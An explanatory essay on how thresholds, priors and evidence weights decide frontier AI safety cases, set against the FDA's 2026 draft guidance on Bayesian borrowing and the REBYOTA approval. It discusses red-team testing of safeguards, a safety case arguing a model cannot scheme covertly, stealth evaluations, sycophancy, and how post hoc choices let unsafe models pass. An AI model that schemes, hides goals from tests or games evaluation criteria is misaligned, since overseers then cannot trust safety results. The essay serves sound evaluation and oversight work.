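# Can the FDA's guidance on selective use of information constrain after-the-fact choices in AI safety cases?

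## How thresholds, priors and weights decide a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the builders of high-rises have since done the same (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have taken it up since 2024. They compare test results with thresholds, add what they know from earlier models, and argue that the new model is safe enough to release.

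A safety case depends on choices that test results don't settle: how high a score is too high, what the record of earlier models shows, and how much that record should count. A developer that makes these choices after seeing the results can make almost any result pass. Drug companies have a similar freedom when they analyse clinical trials. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that asks sponsors of trials using Bayesian statistics to show that they did not obtain or use prior information selectively.

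### What developers test, and what the results trigger

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what harm it could do or help others do, and how well its safeguards hold. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model, which the company offers as Fable with stricter safeguards and as Mythos with looser ones. To measure capability, Anthropic gave the model long virology tasks and virology questions with images, and asked experts to probe how much it could help with biological and chemical weapons. It ran several of these tests on an earlier version without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer scores lower than it could. To test the safeguards, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests and had internal and outside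 testers try to get past its protections against cyber misuse.

A published safety framework sets out what a developer will do in response to such results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. A threshold is the value a test result or probability must reach, or stay below, for a stated conclusion to follow. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area of risk cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

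Few of these thresholds are numbers. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat. Microsoft calls its thresholds qualitative and argues that this makes them more flexible while the science is young. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely far more on quantitative benchmarks. When a threshold is a description, somebody has to judge whether a set of scores fits it.

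Anthropic uses numerical benchmarks to help judge whether a model has crossed its verbal thresholds. One threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. On the long virology tasks, the company treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. With a cutoff of 0.85, only the second score would have counted as notable. On the questions with images, the cutoff was the experts' average of 0.221 and the model scored 0.58, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied the corresponding safeguards, as it had for earlier models. No release decision depended on the second decimal of a score or cutoff in this case, but one easily could.

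### Bayes' theorem by counts

The other two choices are easiest to see in a small calculation. Suppose testers try many times to extract forbidden help from a model, and the developer wants to know the safeguard's underlying failure rate. Each attempt counts as a success if the safeguard holds and a failure if it doesn't.

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what is known about a quantity, such as a failure rate, before the new data arrive. The posterior is the distribution after combining the prior with those data. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each possible failure rate is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the new data at that rate, rescaled so that the total is one.

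For failure rates, statisticians often use a family of priors called Beta distributions, because the multiplication then reduces to addition. A Beta(2, 198) prior acts like 2 failures in 200 earlier attempts, and its average is 2/200, or 1%. If new testing yields *f* failures and *s* successes, the posterior is Beta(2 + *f*, 198 + *s*). (The reading is slightly loose. An analyst who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), would hold Beta(3, 199) after 2 failures in 200. At these sizes the difference is small.)

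If the new model fails 4 times in 100 attempts, the new data alone suggest a failure rate of 4%. Combining these data with the prior from the earlier record gives Beta(6, 294), which has a mean of 2%, half as high.

Borrowing means using results from earlier or related studies in the analysis of a new one. It is appealing when tests are expensive and failures are rare, but its reliability depends on how closely the old model resembles the new one. An analyst who doubts the resemblance can borrow less by multiplying the earlier counts by a weight, which sets how much influence the earlier evidence has. A weight of one half turns 2 failures in 200 tests into 1 in 100, and a weight of zero excludes the earlier results.

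The same 4 failures in 100 attempts then give different answers, here against a threshold of 3%:

| Earlier evidence | Weight | Average failure rate | Below 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 200 | 1 | 6/300 = 2.0% | Yes |
| 2 failures in 200 | 1/2 | 5/200 = 2.5% | Yes |
| 2 failures in 200 | 0 | 4/100 = 4.0% | No |
| 10 failures in 200, from another earlier model | 1 | 14/300 = 4.7% | No |

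The last line changes the prior but not the weight. Raising the threshold to 5% would turn every answer into a yes. The result also depends on how sure the developer must be. This is part of the success criterion, a study's full decision rule, which states what must be shown and with what probability. The first line passes if the average has to be below 3%, but it fails if the developer must be 95% sure that the true rate is below 3%, because the posterior probability of that is about 89%.

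### Data dredging and two things near it

Data dredging means trying several analyses and keeping the one that gives the wanted result. A developer who worked out all four lines of the table and published only the first would be data dredging. Each line might be defensible alone, and a reader who saw only one could not tell that the others existed.

People often confuse data dredging with the selection of favourable evidence, which concerns what goes into the analysis. A developer with two earlier models, one with 2 failures in 200 and the other with 10, might borrow data only from the first. It could record this plan in full months before the new test. Fixing the analysis in advance doesn't prevent this selection, because the developer already knew the earlier results when choosing between them.

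A developer can present all the evidence and still choose the threshold, prior or weight after seeing the results. Statisticians call such a choice post hoc. They call a choice pre-specified if it is fixed and recorded before the relevant results are seen. Data dredging is the worst kind of post hoc choice, but some are innocent, such as dropping scores after discovering a fault in the automatic grader that produced them.

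A developer can also fix a rule in advance whose output depends on the data. For example, a rule might give full weight if the new failure rate is within one percentage point of the old one, and half weight otherwise. If the new rate is 4% and the old rate is 1%, the weight is one half. The developer did not choose that weight after the test, but could not have known it beforehand. This is called data-driven weighting because the new data determine the weight, in this case by how well they agree with the old data.

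### Where published safety cases do their weighing

Most published safety cases for frontier models contain no explicit prior or weights. The evidence is weighed in prose, which makes an after-the-fact choice harder to see.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to Bayesian reasoning, expressed in words. Its argument that the model Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, consistently pursued goals of its own begins with a claim headed "Prior expectations". Earlier models had been widely used, sometimes in high-stakes work, without the warning signs such goals would probably have produced, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor in training and capability. This claim borrows evidence from earlier models, and Anthropic names the conditions for doing so, among them that the earlier model was trained in a similar way and was not dramatically less capable. The report then adds the results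 of new tests and an argument that the model could not have hidden such goals from them. Anthropic considers none of the three claims sufficient alone, but concludes that together they make the chance of such goals "very low". A reader cannot work out how much of that conclusion depends on the earlier models, or how it would change if their evidence were given half the weight.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a finer structure, with separate claims for known and unknown kinds of misalignment, but it still gives its grades in words ("low", "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely"). The September system card puts the model at 161.98 on an index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00, but the risk verdict that draws partly on this index has no probability attached.

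Several passages in that card show how Anthropic weighed evidence in prose once it had the results. The model beat Anthropic's benchmarks on two tests of biological design and prediction, in one case outscoring at least three quarters of the 57 human participants. Anthropic nonetheless judged that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. This was consistent with the tests' stated role, since Anthropic had described them as necessary but insufficient indicators. The deciding evidence came from expert testing, which exposed weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying. It had already cited weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement against the previous model, and it added unreliable accounts of the literature and poor technical calibration because of the new testing.

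In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models had reached the top of its scale) and the targets were simulated people. It also stopped running a set of automated tests of AI research ability after recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them, and now gives most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model. These reasons are respectable, and a saturated test cannot distinguish one strong model from another. But a dangerous model would saturate the test too, and a company would be easier to believe if it had written down beforehand what it would do with a saturated test.

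Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro follows the same pattern. It argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by the outside reviewers Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), found that DeepMind neither put numbers on the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers then tried to weigh the evidence themselves. The natural tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the test results are if the safety claim is true than if it is false. They decided against reporting such ratios because the probabilities would have been "highly subjective", the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right ability at all. They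 used five verbal grades instead. The evidence on stealth gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model does poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the ability in actual use.

One reason to state a weight in words is that a number can make a guess look more rigorous than it is. But a critic of a prose argument can only accept or reject the reasoning, whereas a numerical weight lets them repeat the calculation with a different value and see whether the conclusion changes, which is called a sensitivity analysis. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected the February report's reasoning, finding that it did not adequately support the conclusion, but left open whether the conclusion was right.

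In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) called the card's marginal threshold verdicts "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the biology verdict and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but disagreed with Anthropic over automated AI research. One of the two reasons Anthropic gave in September for staying below that threshold was that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. If the two figures measure the same thing, the result is a pass under a rule that uses the best estimate, but a fail under one that requires confidence that the factor is below 2.

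Writing the safety case late makes these problems worse. Feakins and colleagues object that frontier developers tend to write a safety case at the point of deployment to justify it, whereas developers in older industries build the case alongside the system from the start. A developer that writes its case after seeing the results can also wait until then to set every weight.

There are four competing views on when a developer may settle its thresholds, priors and weights, and it is an open question whether an approach like the FDA's could enforce any of them. The strictest is that developers should fix every choice before testing. Another is that the data should set the weights, by a rule stated in advance. A third is that a developer may revise the analysis after seeing the results if it does so openly. The fourth is that developers should revise the thresholds themselves as they learn more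 about the risks.

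## What the FDA draft asks for and what it leaves open

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) combines two of these four views. Sponsors, the companies that run drug trials, should settle their analysis before the trial starts, but that analysis may include a rule for calculating the weight from the data.

FDA does not require anyone to prove that they avoided cherry-picking. Its leverage comes from its power to refuse a drug. Every page of the draft is headed "Draft — Not for Implementation", and the introduction explains that "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required. Even a final version would not bind sponsors or the agency, and a sponsor could take another approach that satisfies the law.

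The FDA published the draft to meet a commitment under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, then gave the public 60 days to comment before it would begin work on a final version. The guidance was still a draft on June 5, 2026, when Clinical Leader published its trade newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

### The advice on selective use

FDA discusses selective use in its advice on informative priors, which sponsors build from outside evidence such as earlier trials. It asks sponsors to review all the relevant evidence, including any that casts doubt on the drug, and to judge it by criteria written in advance. They should also describe the steps they took to ensure that information "was not selectively obtained or used". FDA's stated concern is that sponsors could pick the favourable studies. In a later checklist for the trial protocol, it also asks them to describe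 every source they excluded and explain why.

"Obtained" and "used" cover different failings. A sponsor obtains evidence selectively if it stops searching once it has found two good studies, and uses evidence selectively if it finds five studies and drops the three bad ones. FDA wants sponsors to guard against the first by setting their inclusion standards before they begin a systematic search, and against the second by listing what they excluded.

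A developer with two earlier models, one much safer than the other, could follow this advice and still borrow data only from the safer one, but it would have to list the other model and give a reason for excluding it. Readers could then dispute that reason, or include the omitted data and redo the calculation.

The weak point is that sponsors usually know the results of the earlier studies, often because they ran them, and can write a criterion, such as a minimum length of follow-up, that only the favourable studies meet. As a remedy, FDA suggests in a single mild sentence that "in some cases" it can help to settle the details of the borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials to be borrowed. This is possible when the earlier trial is still running or when the people designing the borrowing have not seen its results, but it is too late once the trial is finished and published.

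When two trials define success or handle missing patients differently, a sponsor can make them comparable by reanalysing the old data with the new trial's methods. FDA suggests that sponsors consider this, but cautions that reanalysing finished studies "risks overfitting to observed random highs". Someone who tries several reasonable definitions on old data will tend to settle on one that happens to make the drug look better, and the prior then includes that luck as if it were evidence.

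The passage concerns only how a sponsor builds a prior from outside information. It doesn't cover the threshold the result must reach or what the new trial measures. For those, FDA expects sponsors to pre-specify the trial's design and analysis, as they ordinarily would, and it gives separate advice on success criteria.

### Two thresholds in one criterion

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, puts explicit success criteria first among the things that FDA expects sponsors to justify. For a Bayesian trial the criterion usually has the form

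Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*.

Here *d* is the true size of the treatment effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and *c* is the probability the sponsor must reach. The first inequality reverses when lower values are better, as in the earlier safeguard example, where *a* was 3% and *c* was 95%.

A sponsor could make a weak result pass by changing either number, so FDA asks sponsors to justify both. It describes three ways to choose them.

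Sponsors can calibrate the criterion to the type I error rate, which is the chance of declaring a drug effective when it isn't. In a trial meant to show that a drug beats placebo, the sponsor sets *a* to zero and chooses *c* to keep the error rate at or below 2.5% across all the primary and secondary measures together. In the simplest designs, with a prior that carries no information, *c* is about 0.975. In complicated designs, the sponsor simulates many trials of an ineffective drug and raises *c* until no more than 2.5% of them pass. FDA thinks this approach suits trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complex design and have no outside evidence to combine.

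Another way is to read the posterior directly. If the prior accurately summarises what was known, a posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works leaves a 0.02 probability that it doesn't, and the question is whether that is small enough for the disease being treated. FDA considers this approach appropriate for trials that borrow external information, but it is also the most vulnerable to selective evidence. If the sponsor left out the unfavourable trials, the 0.02 is wrong, and a stricter *c* doesn't adequately make up for the missing data.

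Sponsors can also start from benefits and risks. The simple version sets *a* high enough that the benefit outweighs the drug's known harms. The fuller version assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and minimises the expected loss. Let *L*₁ be the loss from approving a useless drug and *L*₂ the loss from rejecting a good one. If the drug works with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*₁ for approval and *pL*₂ for rejection. Approval is better when *p* exceeds *L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₂), so this ratio is the threshold *c*. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, *c* is 19/20, or 0.95, and if it is 39 times as bad, *c* is 0.975. An AI developer who used this method would have to state how much worse it is to give a false pass (deciding that a model is safe enough when it is not) than to cause a needless delay.

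FDA lets the choice among these methods depend on the circumstances of the trial. It recommends no value of *c* for any method except the first. It wants sponsors to submit the criterion at the design stage, early enough for the agency to respond before the trial begins, so the sponsor and the agency negotiate the actual value.

### Weights that vary with the data

FDA calls the weighting of earlier evidence "discounting". The sponsor fixes the weight in static discounting, while in dynamic discounting the weight depends on the data.

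FDA permits both, and explains why sponsors often prefer the dynamic kind. When the new data would be surprising if the prior were right (prior-data conflict), a dynamic method borrows less and so does less damage. But dynamic methods have more settings, including how to measure agreement and how quickly borrowing should fall as agreement worsens. Elastic priors, one family of these methods, accept almost any function for this purpose, and FDA remarks that such flexibility may make a particular choice harder to justify.

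Under the FDA draft, sponsors should describe the method in the protocol and justify its settings. They should simulate how the trial would behave if the prior were wrong, including the case where the drug has no effect. After the trial, they should report how far the data conflicted with the prior and what the posterior would have been with more or less borrowing.

FDA thus distinguishes rules set before the results from choices made after them. A developer would be following FDA's advice if, before seeing the new failure rate, it recorded and justified the earlier rule, which halves the weight when the old and new rates are too far apart. An analyst who chose one half after seeing the new rate would not be, even though the two reports would contain the same numbers. Because the rule sets the weight for any data, anyone can run it on a thousand simulated results and count how often it passes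 a bad model, which isn't possible with an analyst's discretion.

FDA leaves open how strong the borrowing should be. It wants a "reasonable degree of borrowing", which it says depends on the situation and on how relevant the old data are. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE) asked in its comments how a degree of similarity should translate into a degree of borrowing. FDA describes several methods for doing this but doesn't say which settings are right.

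### Why FDA rejects the type I error rate as a measure of borrowing

One could try to limit borrowing based on how much it raises the false positive rate. Suppose an earlier trial and a new one are equally precise, and the earlier one found an effect two standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). Without borrowing, and with *c* at 0.975, the new trial passes if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. With full borrowing, the combined estimate is the average of the two, and the new trial passes with an estimate only about 0.77 standard errors above zero. A useless drug would reach that by chance 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% without borrowing.

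Some statisticians have proposed using this rise to measure how strongly a prior influences a trial. FDA advises against it for two reasons. First, a sponsor who borrows has assumed that the earlier evidence is relevant, and that evidence points to an effect, so judging the borrowing by what happens when there is no effect is inconsistent with that assumption. Second, a dynamic method borrows little when the new results are close to zero, which keeps the error rate down and can hide how much the method borrows when the results are further from zero.

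The second reason is sound within limits, but the first will persuade only people who already accept the prior. A regulator who suspects that a sponsor chose a flattering prior wants to know what happens if that prior is wrong, and the 22% shows this. FDA partly concedes the point by asking for simulations in which the drug has no effect. FDA prefers to measure the amount of borrowing by effective sample size, which expresses a prior as a number of patients. The earlier Beta(2, 198) prior has an effective sample size of 200 attempts.

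### REBYOTA

The FDA's first example of borrowing from an earlier trial is REBYOTA, an enema of bacteria from donated stool. It prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea and colitis. The review documents show how the numbers set in advance worked in practice.

The maker, Rebiotix, first planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each, according to FDA's briefing document for its advisory committee (FDA, 2022). But FDA had chosen not to enforce its usual requirements for faecal transplants, so patients could get them outside a trial, and Rebiotix struggled to recruit. It proposed a single phase 3 trial that would borrow data from its phase 2 trial, and FDA agreed. The phase 2 trial had ended in 2015, before the phase 3 trial began. Rebiotix used the phase 2 data to design the borrowing, so nobody could choose the method blind to those results.

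On its own, the phase 2 trial had been inconclusive. Treatment succeeded in 25 of the 44 patients assigned to one dose of the drug and in 19 of the 44 assigned to placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.20). Rebiotix borrowed only from these two groups and left out a third, which received two doses, because it wanted to sell the one-dose treatment. FDA now asks sponsors to list and explain exclusions like this one, and Rebiotix had a good reason for it.

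*FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety* (Adewuni and Gao, 2022) describes two thresholds that Rebiotix and FDA set for the posterior probability that the drug beats placebo. A result above the higher threshold, initially 0.99943, could stand in for two successful phase 3 trials. A result above the lower one, initially 0.97706, would count as one successful trial. Both thresholds were calibrated to type I error rates as if there were no borrowing between trials. A hierarchical model determined the weight of the borrowed data. This dynamic method treats the two trials as members of one family and borrows more when their results agree.

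The model gave a posterior probability of 0.991, which is between the two thresholds. The patient counts allow a rough check of how much the phase 2 data contributed to this result. The first three rows below come from a simple calculation with fixed weights and almost uninformative priors, and the last row is the result the FDA reported.

| Weight on phase 2 | Success with REBYOTA | Success with placebo | Difference | Probability that REBYOTA is better |
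|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 62.4% | 8.8 points | about 0.92 |
| 1/2 | 70.5% | 58.7% | 11.8 points | about 0.98 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 56.3% | 13.7 points | about 0.994 |
| Set by the model | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points | 0.991 |

No weight between zero and one on the phase 2 patients would have reached the higher threshold. The phase 3 trial alone would have missed the lower threshold too, and clears it only once each phase 2 patient counts for roughly 0.4 of a new patient. The model's result is close to what a fixed weight of 0.8 would have given.

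Most of the gain came from the placebo group, where borrowing lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. Differences between the trials' patients, rather than the drug, might explain this. The phase 2 trial generally required at least two earlier recurrences and the phase 3 trial only one, and each recurrence makes another more likely. Phase 2 also supplied a larger share of the combined placebo patients (43 of 128) than of the treated ones (39 of 216). If the phase 2 patients were harder to treat, pooling would lower the placebo group's success rate more than the treated group's and make the drug look better than it is. FDA judged the trials similar enough to justify borrowing, and accepted the dynamic model because they weren't identical.

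FDA's reviewers questioned whether the two trials were comparable, because they differed in their definitions of treatment success, length of follow-up and criteria for including patients in the analysis. During its review, when the results were already known, FDA asked Rebiotix to apply the phase 3 definitions to the phase 2 data. This raised the posterior probability from 0.986 to 0.991 in the main analysis and lowered it from 0.987 to 0.986 in a broader group of patients.

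This was a post hoc reanalysis of a finished study, the practice that FDA warns about in the 2026 draft. It is tolerable because the agency, rather than the company that stood to gain, requested it to make the trials comparable, and because both versions are on record and lead to the same conclusion. Rebiotix had also found that its planned analysis used phase 2 data that wrongly left out six patients. It still presented that analysis as primary, because the plan called for it, and reported the corrected version beside it.

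The thresholds also had to allow for the trial's two early looks at the data, because looking more than once makes a chance success more likely. At the end of the study, Rebiotix recalculated them from the number of patients actually available at each look. The higher threshold fell to 0.9993275 and the lower to 0.9750338. These changes were small, and the result falls between the two thresholds under both the original and recalculated values, though a purist might object to any threshold that changes after the data are in.

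The choice of *a* mattered more. Rebiotix had to show only that the effect was greater than zero. Adewuni and Gao also gave the probabilities of larger effects, which were 0.978 for an improvement of more than 2 percentage points, 0.930 for more than 5 and 0.715 for more than 10. With *c* at 0.975, the drug passes if *a* is zero or 2 points and fails if *a* is 5.

Before the analysis, FDA had concluded that a result above the higher threshold would be enough to demonstrate effectiveness, according to *Fecal microbiota, (Rebyota)* (2023), a drug summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). When the result missed that threshold, FDA considered the data further and put the question to its advisory committee in September 2022. In November, Wang's *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2022) recorded the review committee's recommendation to approve the drug, and FDA approved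 it that year. In the 2026 draft, FDA notes that the analysis supported the drug's effectiveness but doesn't mention the missed threshold.

Approval may well have been right, since patients had few other options and the drug probably works. But the pre-set numbers constrained Rebiotix much more than they constrained FDA. They defined clear success but left the agency to decide afterwards what to do with a result between success and failure. An AI developer that sets thresholds for its own models is both the company being tested and the judge, so it would get to make that decision about its own results.

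### What the commenters wanted changed

Most of the comments on the draft that discuss pre-specification are about the burden it imposes. Al-Faruque (2026) summarised several of them in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*. PhRMA, the drug industry's main lobby group, asked FDA to balance its expectations for specification and documentation against the need for flexibility. It objected in particular to heavy demands on priors that carry no outside information, because there is little to justify in them. That seems fair, because such a prior gives a sponsor less room to pick favourable evidence.

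The Biotechnology Innovation Organization worried that the advice on specifying priors, borrowing and sensitivity analysis would discourage sponsors from using Bayesian methods, and it asked FDA not to require more documentation for these methods than for traditional statistics. But a sponsor that borrows information makes more choices than one that doesn't, and it has to document them. The group had a stronger case for asking FDA to specify when sponsors must calibrate to the type I error rate.

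The company EMD Serono wanted more pre-specification and suggested that sponsors whose trials are not calibrated to type I error should state in advance how often they expect to look at the data. The American Academy of Pediatrics, by contrast, wanted FDA to make clear that there is no rigid cut-off for the age of borrowed data, and that sponsors should ask whether old data still reflect current practice. A fixed cut-off would be easy to check but could exclude good evidence.

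The comment from Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, touches on whether FDA could catch a sponsor that broke the rules. FDA asks for documented code and enough detail to reproduce the results. Duke-Margolis replied that some sponsors cannot share complete datasets or algorithms because another company owns them or the law restricts their transfer. FDA would then rely more on the sponsor's own account of what it did. The institute also observed that the right degree of down-weighting can be hard to find when a pilot study and the main trial disagree, which is when the weight matters most.

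### The European Medicines Agency's questions

European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency adopted its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) in the same month that the FDA published its draft, and it is mostly a list of questions. The agency plans to release a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

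FDA accepts that a trial that borrows information need not always control its type I error rate, if sponsor and agency agree. The European agency treats the loss of that control as a problem to solve, and asks which other error rates could be acceptable and what a sponsor would need to show. It also asks how much detail sponsors should pre-specify in the protocol or the analysis plan, but FDA already has a long list. The European agency asks how sponsors generate, collect and interpret the data behind a prior, and proposes to examine the risk of using the same prior information several times, but it has no passage on selective evidence as direct as FDA's.

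It proposes one check that FDA does not name, a "tipping point" analysis. Unlike an ordinary sensitivity analysis, this starts from a passing result and works backwards to the priors that would produce it, so that readers can judge whether those priors are plausible. The weight of roughly 0.4 in the REBYOTA calculation is a tipping point. Readers who think a phase 2 patient should count for less than that should conclude that the trial missed even its lower threshold, and they can do so without knowing when or why Rebiotix chose its weight.

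## The case for fixing every choice before testing

On the strictest of the four views, a developer should fix its thresholds, priors, weights and the rest of its success criterion before it tests a model. It should also register them by depositing a dated copy of the plan somewhere the developer can't change it without anyone noticing. The argument is about how strong the evidence from a pass is, so it applies equally to honest developers, such as a careful team that sees a disappointing score and sincerely concludes that the old threshold was a little too strict.

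### When a pass counts as evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the underlying idea severity. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. A smoke alarm with no battery stays silent in every house, so its silence is no evidence against a fire.

In the earlier example of a safeguard test with 100 attempts, suppose the new model's true failure rate is 6%, twice the 3% threshold, and the developer can borrow the old record of 2 failures in 200. The developer passes the model if the average failure rate is below the threshold.

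| Choices | Failures allowed in 100 | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: threshold 3%, weight 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Fixed: threshold 3%, weight 1/2 | 4 | 28% |
| Fixed: threshold 3%, weight 1 | 6 | 61% |
| Post hoc: any of these weights, threshold 3% or 5% | 12 | 99% |

In the last row, the developer waits for the result and then chooses whichever weight and threshold it needs to pass. This amounts to always using the most lenient combination, because any result that passes under a stricter combination also passes under the most lenient one. Readers then learn almost nothing about the model from a pass.

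In the third row, a developer that registered full weight months ahead would still give this model a false pass 61% of the time. Registration therefore doesn't make a test severe, but it lets anyone calculate that rate before the test. Nobody can calculate the figure in the last row for a developer that hasn't disclosed which other weights and thresholds it would have accepted.

Severity matters less to readers who have all the raw counts and can apply their own threshold. Most safety cases weigh their evidence in prose, so their readers can't do this.

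### Selective reporting in Bayesian analysis

Some Bayesians think their methods avoid this problem because Bayes' theorem has no term for what the analyst would have done with other data.

In *Posterior-Hacking* (2014), the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn argues against this defence, saying that selective reporting invalidates Bayesian results just as it invalidates conventional significance tests. Suppose a developer treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand and wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 3%. With 100 attacks, it needs zero failures, which give a posterior probability of 95.4%; one failure gives only 81%. A safeguard that fails exactly 3% of the time will show zero failures in about 5% of such tests. But if the developer runs five independent sets of 100 attacks and publishes only the best, the chance of reporting zero failures rises to 22%, while the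 posterior calculated from that result is still 95.4%.

The formula would usually reveal the problem if it were applied to all 500 attempts, because about 15 of them would have failed. A Bayesian who knew about the selection could also allow for it by asking how probable it is that the best of five sets would be clean. But readers can do neither if the developer doesn't mention the other four sets.

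If a developer sees the new model's failure rate before choosing which earlier model to borrow data from, the new data are counted twice, first in choosing the prior and again in updating it. The FDA's advice to settle the prior and the success criterion at the design stage guards against this.

### How far analysis choices move safety results

All this matters because reasonable analyses of the same model can differ. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much they differ, using six leading models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks tested for social bias, falsehoods, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and misjudged refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, another adds a critic, and a third, called map-reduce, splits a question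 into parts and merges the answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before scoring 60,112 responses.

Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, while the other scaffolds each lowered it by only 0.8. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and found that the form could matter more than the scaffold. The share of safe answers rose from 94.3% with multiple choice to 99.2% with open-ended questions on bias, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy.

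The form of the question changed which model looked best. With multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy in 57.1% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42.1%. With open-ended questions, Opus resisted it in 75.0% and GPT-5.2 in 60.0%. If a developer required a score of at least 50%, Opus would fail with multiple choice and pass with open-ended questions.

These gaps may reflect differences in scoring as well as wording, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. This hardly affects the argument about registration, since the developer also chooses the scoring method.

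The scoring method also had large effects. Detecting refusals by keyword search instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings in Gringras's study. The registered plan had specified the AI judge. Gringras's log of departures from the plan lists the scoring method as a departure that has since been corrected, so registration gave the study a specified method to return to.

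Gringras also repeated the analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, a method known as specification curve analysis. The harm from map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 combinations of the main set. The result for the scaffold with a critic was much more sensitive to these choices. The main analysis had found a small decline in safety, but 74.2% of an exploratory set of 384 combinations, covering five of the models, showed a significant improvement. A company selling such a scaffold could have reported that improvement in good faith.

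The study shows that this freedom is large enough to reverse a verdict, at least on these benchmarks. It doesn't show how often developers exploit the freedom, and it didn't test for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. It also publicly reports that a registered prediction failed. Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect truthfulness, but map-reduce cut the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

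### Who asks for registration in AI safety testing

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each.

To earn half credit on one criterion, a report must state which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion, in particular a higher risk level. To earn full credit, it must also state whether the developer had registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. Such a report would have to answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold.

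McCaslin and colleagues justify the criterion with Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and they want to prevent "goal-post shifting". Yet a developer can earn full credit by admitting that it registered nothing, because STREAM grades the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Similarly, another criterion requires developers to disclose whether they set the score ranges that count as worrying or reassuring before or after the run, but the recommendation to set them beforehand carries no points. Requiring disclosure is weaker than requiring registration, but it would still help, because readers usually can't tell at present whether a threshold was set before or after the run, and few companies would want to admit that they chose one after seeing the score.

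Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes further for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. Kaur proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the rates of harm they aim to detect, how they will sample prompts and their decision criteria.

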